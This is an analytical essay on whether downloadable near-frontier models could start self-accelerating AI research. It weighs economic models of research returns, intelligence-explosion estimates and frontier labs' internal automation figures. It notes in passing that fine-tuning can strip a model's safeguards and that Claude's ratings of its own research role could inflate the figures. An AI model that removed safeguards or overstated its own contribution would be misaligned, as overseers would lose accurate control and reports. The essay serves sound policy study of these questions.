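# Whether public near-frontier AI models can start a feedback loop in AI research

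## Public models, frontier models and the case for restraint

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight models now trail the most capable closed ones by months. This gap matters because of an old worry that AI models might become good enough at AI research for progress to start speeding itself up. If that requires a more capable model than anyone has yet built, companies and governments can prevent it by agreeing not to build one, but such an agreement comes too late if a model that people can already download is enough.

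### What a downloader gets

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November 2026. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Much of what a model has learned is stored in these numbers, which Krywko (2026) compares to dials in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

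Users of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models send text to the company's servers and get text back, but someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can run it on their own machines, where Moonshot cannot turn it off. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their choice. The licence permits running, fine-tuning and redistributing the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only large businesses face conditions. A firm that sells access to the model and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very big products must display the model's name.

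Moonshot can't take the release back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people can copy published weights indefinitely, and that fine-tuning can get round a model's safeguards at little cost. Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing cybersecurity data from the training. Metro Libre reports that the final model still solves 81% of a hard in-house set of security problems, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version. This is a weak limit, and a downloader with the right data could try to train the skill back in.

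The download leaves out most of what went into making the model. Özcan and colleagues note that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe. This is why the Stanford computer scientist James Landay insists, in Krywko's article, that "open weight" and "open source" are different. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can therefore change it, but does not get instructions for building its successor.

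Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual 16-bit precision and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which rules out a home graphics card, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The previous model, Kimi K3, is the same size, and the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 Nvidia H100 chips for $64 an hour, a price a small firm or a university group could pay.

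Training Kimi K3 took far more chips than running it does, and better ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found traces in the model's weights of the type of chip that first generated them. He estimated that the training run used about 4,500 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in a cluster worth $200–300 million. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), which reports his analysis, stresses that the number is a calculation that depends on guesses about how long the run lasted and how efficiently it used the chips. Training would still have taken far more chips than running the model if the estimate were off by a factor of three. Some open-weight models need much less hardware to run. Meta says that its Muse Spark Open, released in October, works on two desktop Mac Studios, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*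 (2026).

### Frontier and near-frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop of frontier company staff, academics and officials, reports that companies often use new models in their own research before the public sees them. The publicly known frontier models in November 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) lists that month's launches, and nobody outside the companies can download any of them.

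A near-frontier model matches what the frontier could do some months earlier, and K3.1 Pro roughly fits that description. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical jobs done through a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 70.0% with tools and beat all the closed models in Moonshot's comparison. Five days after Moonshot released the weights, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and reported 74.2% on the same exam.

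The vendors reported these numbers themselves, and no outsider had checked Moonshot's when news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* covered the launch. The results are also uneven, with K3.1 Pro scoring 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores models by whether real users confirm that a task is done, complain, or have to correct the model. Its predecessor, K3, was similarly uneven, scoring close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but far behind in mathematics and on an independent British test of cyber skills, according to The Decoder.

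Because single tests are so erratic, comparing models over time requires a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), partly because any one benchmark stops being useful within one to three years, once the best models approach full marks. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, and that the best open-weight models have been four months behind it on average since January 2026.

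The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Mozilla gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that the model succeeds roughly half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about that long. The measure is useful here because research consists largely of long tasks.

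Terminal work and long tasks both call for an AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it repeatedly run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. In one of Moonshot AI's in-house tests, K3.1 Pro worked as an agent on a simulated human body with 402 muscle components, which at first collapsed within seconds. Over 167 missions, the model studied its experimental results, diagnosed faults and revised the controller until the figure walked for 11.2 seconds. The company chose the example, so it gives little indication of how often such efforts fail. But the work resembles AI research, much of which consists of running experiments, finding out why they went wrong and trying again.

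AI research (often called "AI R&D") here means the work of making better AI models, which takes ideas, code, experiments, data and training methods. Toner and colleagues divide it by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build the practice environments in which models train. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding.

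### The feedback loop

If a company's model writes experiment code quickly and well, its researchers can test more ideas in a month, and some of them work. The next model is then more capable, or needs fewer chips to train, and it takes over a bit more of the research. In this feedback loop, AI improves the research that produces better AI. The loop does not necessarily keep accelerating, because each round may bring a smaller gain than the last as researchers use up the easy ideas. The question of whether the gains outpace the growing difficulty has a formal answer.

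The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues quote his prediction that afterward "the intelligence of man would be left far behind."

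Good thought that a machine better than anyone at everything would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't address whether a lesser machine would be enough, such as a model that is only as good as a middling research engineer but that its owner can run in ten thousand copies at once. Good also treated design as purely intellectual work, but AI researchers today mostly find out what works by running experiments on expensive chips, and even a brilliant designer would be stuck without them.

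In more recent accounts, the loop starts earlier and more slowly. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes on a growing share of research tasks until the process runs without people, and capabilities then expand rapidly if no persistent bottleneck appears. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that such an explosion is possible, but not on how likely it is. Those with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much sooner. The two camps make such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data on automation may not settle their disagreement, and it may be impossible to detect an explosion or rule one out in advance.

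### The case for restraint in four steps

Nobody needs to settle that dispute to want some insurance against an explosion. The obvious policy is a frontier-training limit, a rule or agreement that stops or slows the training of models beyond the present frontier. As far as the feedback loop goes, the case for it looks like this:

1. AI progress can accelerate itself only once AI models are above some level of capability. Call this level the automation threshold. Above it, AI with enough compute can start a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues even with human labour and compute held fixed.
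2. Public models are below the threshold.
3. Nobody can raise public models above it without frontier training.
4. So a limit on frontier training keeps the loop from starting, even while weights go on spreading.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Those steps concern public models, and they show at most that people who download the models can't start the loop. Companies' existing closed models may be above the threshold even if every public model is below it. The conclusion follows only if those closed models are also below the threshold or their owners refrain from using them to start the loop.

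The third step is also somewhat doubtful. K3.1 Pro, released only three months after Kimi K3, is the same model with much more post-training. In this stage, a model that has already learned from a large body of text practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot AI reports that the extra post-training raised the score on its own test of long coding jobs from 55.95% to 61.2%. On Agent Arena, which scores a model's improvement over the average, K3.1 Pro has +5.1% and K3 has +0.9%. Evidently, someone with chips and skill can sometimes improve a published model a good deal without training a bigger one. But Moonshot had its own staff, data and training system, and it is much less clear whether an outsider could do as much with only the weights.

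### Where the threshold could lie

If the threshold lies at or below the level of public models, anyone with enough compute and skill can already start the loop, and a limit on frontier training would not stop them. Restraint would have to target compute instead. Models of K3's class have been public since July 2026 without any visible runaway, which is weak evidence that the threshold is higher. It is weak because few people who download the models have thousands of chips to spare, and the early stages of a loop might not be visible from outside.

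If the threshold lies between public models and the frontier, a handful of companies could start the loop with models they already have. Halting new training would not be enough to prevent this, because the companies would also have to refrain from using their existing models for AI research at scale. Public models would be only months short of the threshold, so the success of a halt would depend heavily on whether they kept improving after frontier models stopped.

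The four steps were designed for a threshold above the frontier. In that case, no one has a model that could start the loop, so it is enough to ensure that no one trains such a model. Even then, the limit must bind everyone who can train past the frontier, including developers who publish their weights, and the threshold must be far enough away that post-training and better agent software can't bring existing models up to it.

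The feedback loop may start gradually rather than at the sharp threshold assumed so far. Toner and colleagues found that each new generation of models takes on research tasks that previously needed people. If that continues smoothly, the loop would have no specific start date. Public models would already be speeding up research somewhat, and frontier models more. A limit on training would then hold the speedup near its present size rather than prevent it altogether, as it could if there were a sharp threshold.

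The threshold also assumes enough compute, so capability is only half of the definition. A weaker model with many chips can sometimes do the work of a stronger one by making more attempts and keeping the best, so the capability required probably depends on how much hardware is available. Those who have a model's weights may not have that hardware. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that open weights get around this problem by letting the model run on chips that other companies have bought. That seems right for serving customers, but chips busy with customers aren't running AI experiments, and a feedback loop would need someone to gather enough chips into one research programme.

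## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

The feedback loop keeps accelerating only if AI's help with research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how much help that takes. They added AI to a standard model of innovation and estimated the model's parameters as well as public data allow.

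### Why progress normally slows

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks one quantity, algorithmic efficiency. This is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. Matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text took about 1/700 as much training compute in 2026 as in 2019, an average efficiency gain of about 2.5x a year.

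In the Jones model, how much improvement researchers find in a year depends on the number of researchers and on how much their predecessors found. Past discoveries can speed up research, because new ideas build on old ones, or slow it down, because the easy ideas are gone. Economists measure the net effect with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency lets researchers find 0.5% more improvement per year, the elasticity is 0.5.

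With an elasticity of 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency falls if the number of researchers stays the same, even though past discoveries help them. Once efficiency has quadrupled, they add twice as much to it each year as before, but the total is four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. With an elasticity of 1, the growth rate would stay constant. Above 1, it would rise as efficiency grew, even without new researchers.

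Traditional industries don't meet that condition. Economists who studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors found elasticities well below 1, so steady progress required ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past discoveries alone aren't enough to sustain steady progress. AI algorithms have improved at a steady pace while companies multiplied their staff and chips every year, and the Jones model implies that the pace would drop if this growth stopped.

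### The path back through capability

AI differs from wheat in that the product can do research. Cunningham and colleagues add this path, from better algorithms to a more capable model and back to research, to the Jones model and call it the core feedback loop. They also combine human researchers, AI agents and the chips used for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The strength of the whole then depends on four elasticities:

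- *a* is the response of new improvements to existing efficiency, as in the Jones model.
- *b* is the response of new improvements to research effort.
- *x* is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- *k* is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

A gain in efficiency passes through *k*, *x* and *b* in turn before it comes back as new improvements, so the strength of the core loop is the product of the three. Adding the direct effect *a* gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

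*a* + (*b* × *x* × *k*) > 1

To get a version that is easier to measure, subtract *a* from both sides and divide by 1 − *a*, which is positive so long as past discoveries can't sustain an acceleration by themselves:

*b* / (1 − *a*) × *x* × *k* > 1

AI research by AI speeds itself up only if the product of three factors exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor is enough to stop the acceleration.

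### Putting in the numbers

One can estimate the return to research without knowing *a* and *b* separately. Growing effort speeds up progress, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. When progress is steady, these effects cancel out, so *b* times the growth rate of effort equals (1 − *a*) times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging this equation gives the return to research as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

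Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. For efficiency, they rely on a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For effort, they note that staff at the leading companies has grown 2–3x a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3x. These rates imply a return to research of 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort has doubled algorithmic efficiency.

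The estimate of how much algorithmic efficiency raises capability comes from Epoch AI's data. Across many models, the ECI score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a slope of about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. Tripling algorithmic efficiency would then add about 7 ECI points, and doubling it about 4.5.

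There is almost no direct evidence of how strongly research effort responds to capability, the remaining factor *x*, so the economists calculate how large it would have to be. For 1 × *x* × 6.5 to exceed 1, *x* must exceed about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

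The 15% figure assumes a return to research of 1, which in the simplest case means that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. Each doubling also adds 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, the 4.5 points together roughly double it, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last. If each point added only 9%, effort would rise by about half, and each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

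The economists roughly estimate that AI's uplift so far has averaged 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with the coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since claimed a 4x uplift in a company survey. A 4x uplift over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

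Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift, and that research output rises less than the speed of individual tasks because research requires more than labour. The calculation also mixes figures for different models, since the 4x comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In a later note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, two of the authors described the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

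The return to research is uncertain too, because estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary a lot. The table applies the same formula to the main estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still tripling each year. The "entire stack" includes improvements made after pretraining.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Required gain in effort per ECI point |
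|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | The entire stack | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | The entire stack | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency really improves 10x a year, the claimed 9% per point would already be enough. But 10x is hard to reconcile with the slope of 6.5. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year, so with a further 10x from algorithms, the frontier should have risen by about 24 or 25 ECI points a year. Epoch AI has measured about 14. Lowering the slope to match that measurement brings the requirement back up to about 13%, and the same correction raises the requirement for 3x progress to nearly 19%. Both are above 9%, but the correction depends on data on training compute since 2024, which are scarce.

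### The return to the next point

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the next ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort, whatever the model's current score. If every point added 20%, fairly weak models could have started a self-sustaining acceleration years ago, whereas at 5% even very capable models couldn't start one. The first step in the case for restraint was that progress can accelerate itself only once models are above some level of capability. Such an automation threshold exists only if the gain per point rises with capability, and it lies where that gain passes about 15%.

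Gains in AI capability probably do help research more as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to a researcher. One reason to expect this pattern is that AI so far does only some research tasks. While people still do most of them, a better model speeds up only a small part of the work. As AI takes over more tasks, each gain in capability affects more of the work, and researchers can concentrate on the rest.

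The economists' formula for AI labour supports the same conclusion. It assumes that AI's contribution depends on how many copies a company runs and how good they are. How strongly research effort responds to capability then equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a factor for the value of quality relative to quantity. Older data on trading training compute for inference compute put that factor at 0.15–0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the required 15%. At 0.15, it would fall just short even if it spent the whole budget on running AI.

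No company publishes the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's was at most 1% at the start of that period. By the end, it could have been anything from trivial to large.

If the return has been rising, the 9% average also understates today's return. For example, if the first 8 of those 16 points added only 1% each, the last 8 must have added about 18% each to reach 4x overall, which is above the requirement. The 1% is invented and the 4x is doubtful, but the example shows that a low average since early 2025 is compatible with a high return today. Measuring today's return would require comparing two recent models on the same research.

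### What Eth and Davidson's *r* measures

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier analysis from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) also examine whether researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, but they assume that AI already does all the research. They hold the number of chips constant and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. They explain the idea with a toy example.

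In a simple example, a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the work grows faster than the workforce. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop it at some point, and nobody knows how far off they are.

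Eth and Davidson express the difference with one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. During steady growth, *r* is essentially the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

The other two factors disappear because of how Eth and Davidson define software progress. Once AI does all the research, they count software as having doubled when the AI researchers get twice as much done, so the response of capability to efficiency and the response of research to capability multiply to 1. With today's claimed 9% per point, they multiply to only about 0.6. The return to research of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use would therefore be too low today, but right on the boundary after full automation.

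To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The most relevant field with good data is computer vision, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. A much cruder comparison of progress in algorithms generally with growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates gives about 4.

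Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates of *r* upward, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, which might double *r*, and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency gains, which might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between about 1 and 4.

The evidence for an explosion is weaker than that range suggests. The vision estimate alone extends from below 1 to above it, and it measures the computing power needed to train a model, while the toy example depends on reducing the computing power needed to run one. Linear programming and logic solvers usually don't use deep learning. The two doublings are informed guesses. All the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, and *r* could be much lower with a fixed number of chips. In any case, *r* must fall as software approaches its physical limits.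 So an *r* above 1 after full automation is plausible, but these estimates are too weak to show that it is likely.

Eth and Davidson's toy example includes an effect that the core loop leaves out. Better software can reduce the compute needed to run a model, as well as the compute needed to train it. When running a model takes less compute, an owner with a fixed number of chips can run more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this effect as a second loop. Its strength adds to that of the core loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

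### Fast progress without a runaway

Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. Suppose that software takes one month to double when AI first automates all the research, and that *r* is 0.7. According to Eth and Davidson, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress is clearly slowing, but software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to today's pace, which depends on growing amounts of hardware as well as better software.

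If progress is faster when full automation arrives, the first year after it is faster too. With an initial doubling time of three days and an *r* of 0.9, Eth and Davidson calculate about five years of progress at today's rate in the first year, one and a half years' worth in the second and one in the third. A technical note on the Alignment Forum reached a similar result. With an *r* of 0.7, median estimates for the other inputs and no growth in compute, it still found 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, according to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*.

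When AI that can do the whole job of AI research first becomes available, a company goes from hundreds or thousands of researchers to the equivalent of far more, working around the clock. This causes a large one-off jump in the speed of progress. The jump doesn't depend on *r*, which determines whether progress then keeps getting faster. Compute growth can prolong the speed-up, because more chips can run more and better AI researchers. Forethought's calculator for this case assumes that training and inference compute keep growing at a constant rate after automation, and its results show a speed-up even without an explosion.

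The distinction between self-sustaining acceleration and a one-off jump matters for restraint because they call for different evidence. Showing that the loop can't sustain itself would rule out a runaway, but not several years of progress in a single year. A government that worries about having too little time to react should care about the one-off jump as well. The jump depends on how much of the research AI can do, so it is tied directly to a model's capability level, unlike the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

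Revenue could also keep progress accelerating where the core loop is too weak to do so alone. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of these economic loops adds to that of the core loop. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because building data centres takes longer than changing code. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration used here also holds compute fixed, so it excludes growth that a company buys with its profits. A company's AI progress could therefore accelerate for years on its own revenue without passing the 15% test.

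### Narrow acceleration and spurts that stall

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if the skills that improve AI algorithms differ from the skills that matter in the rest of the economy. Only the first kind is part of the loop. AI could then get better at optimising AI faster and faster, while its ability to run a business or treat a patient improved at the usual pace. They consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably show up first in work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics.

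A narrow acceleration could still spread to other areas. An AI that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. But the acceleration could also stay narrow if broader skills depend on data that better algorithms don't supply.

An acceleration can also stop soon after it starts, because AI helps with some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Early improvements reduce the total noticeably, and progress may well accelerate. Later, the other step uses nearly all of the compute, and further improvements to the first barely reduce the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this short-lived acceleration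 a growth spurt.

A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If the code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their theoretical capacity, perfect code would run only twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. The economists expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with finding better model designs, which may require an expensive training run to test properly.

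Some experimental evidence supports the idea of spurts. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents were cheaper at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, and that spending more on running them currently adds little. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model that competitors had already been optimising for a long time, so they don't measure AI research in general.

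A spurt could be long despite ceilings and bottlenecks. The two METR researchers say an acceleration might not last because of limited data, limited compute or AI's narrow skills, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If AI also learns to improve the second training step, a stalled spurt can start again.

### Lambert's lossy loop

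The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks friction will keep the loop from causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he argues that an intelligence explosion needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects the efficiency losses to be large enough that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

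Lambert's first objection is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but that doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and he doubts that agents built to improve one number will learn to do that soon. He also recalls that "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

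Lambert's second objection is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. He compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which adding processors speeds up only the part of a task that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even unlimited processors make it at most ten times faster. He expects the sequential part of research to be the intuition of a few very good people and the time that experiments take. He also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the computing budget, but considers this a smaller obstacle.

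In terms of the condition, Lambert mostly argues that research effort responds weakly to capability and will continue to do so. That fits the NanoGPT result and the average of 9%. His argument about numbers is less decisive, because it shows diminishing returns from running more copies of the same model, while the condition depends on what a better model adds. A better model might coordinate its own copies, propose more varied ideas, or choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. Lambert expects models to run into the same coordination problem as people, but he doesn't show that it would be as severe for them.

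Readers of Interconnects pressed Lambert on similar points. One asked whether the friction is a permanent feature of research or might shrink as models get better at dividing up work. Another thought that AI would soon produce unlimited training data in mathematics and programming. Lambert replied that models are "quite awful" at making their own data but good at getting the most out of existing data. A third complained that "lossy" was the wrong word, because the essay is about bottlenecks, with little on improvements that damage other abilities. Lambert answered that the idea needed a name to catch on.

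The most substantial challenge came from a reader who asked whether researchers could turn much of their work into easily checked tasks, which AI already does well. He linked to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at software projects that would take a person years or even decades, as long as they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Its author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice his earlier estimate. Lambert's first objection is much weaker if most AI research can be turned into such tasks. If the important parts can't, faster coding would speed up research only until those parts became the bottleneck.

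More argument is unlikely to settle this. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call for experiments because experts disagree so widely. The most useful experiment for testing the condition would be a randomised trial of how additional capability affects research. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they would like to have. An AI company could give some of its teams a new model and leave the others with the previous one, then compare how much their research improves. If the two models were one ECI point apart, as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are, the difference between the teams would have to exceed 15% to meet the condition.

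## What the leading laboratories' records say about the level required

Without such a trial, the best evidence of where the automation threshold lies comes from the records of companies that use the strongest models in their own research. Most of what is public concerns Anthropic, which released several measures during 2026 and then let METR examine its internal data. The resulting figures range from 1.1x to 52x, largely because they measure different things. A model can finish one task fifty times faster without speeding up the arrival of the company's next model, which the feedback loop depends on.

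### Code, tests and the work that Claude leads

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic reported this figure in its June essay *When AI builds itself*, but warned that it is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

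Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up the same piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models evidently improved a great deal at work that a computer can check by timing the result. But Anthropic doesn't train its models 52 times faster, and its engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they actually use.

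Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks also rose, from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

The most direct measure of automation is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any tendency by Claude to overrate its own role would inflate the figures.

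Even taken at face value, Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude finished that share instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would need as long as before for the other 74%. The real gain could be larger because Claude does help with the rest, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

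People have extrapolated from the six-month jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The projection would require the remaining three quarters of the work to be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was.

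### What staff believe about their own speed

The 4x uplift that Anthropic's engineers claimed with Mythos Preview would be enormous if it were literally true. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that Anthropic would have to be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could all work four hours, without tiring, for every hour that passes. The speed-up would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely, and would expect advanced AI far sooner if he came to believe it.

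In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already concluded that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to estimate their own speed-up accurately.

One way to avoid the problem is to start from what engineers produce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in merged code to estimate how much a researcher's total output must have risen. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, he argues, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled that output. The conclusion is his own, some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude checked the mathematics. His assumption about code quality is also questionable, given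 Anthropic's warning about counting lines.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls by October, employees who used the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. If the whole company had become 12 times as fast, it would now make a year's progress every month.

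### Where agents still need people

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

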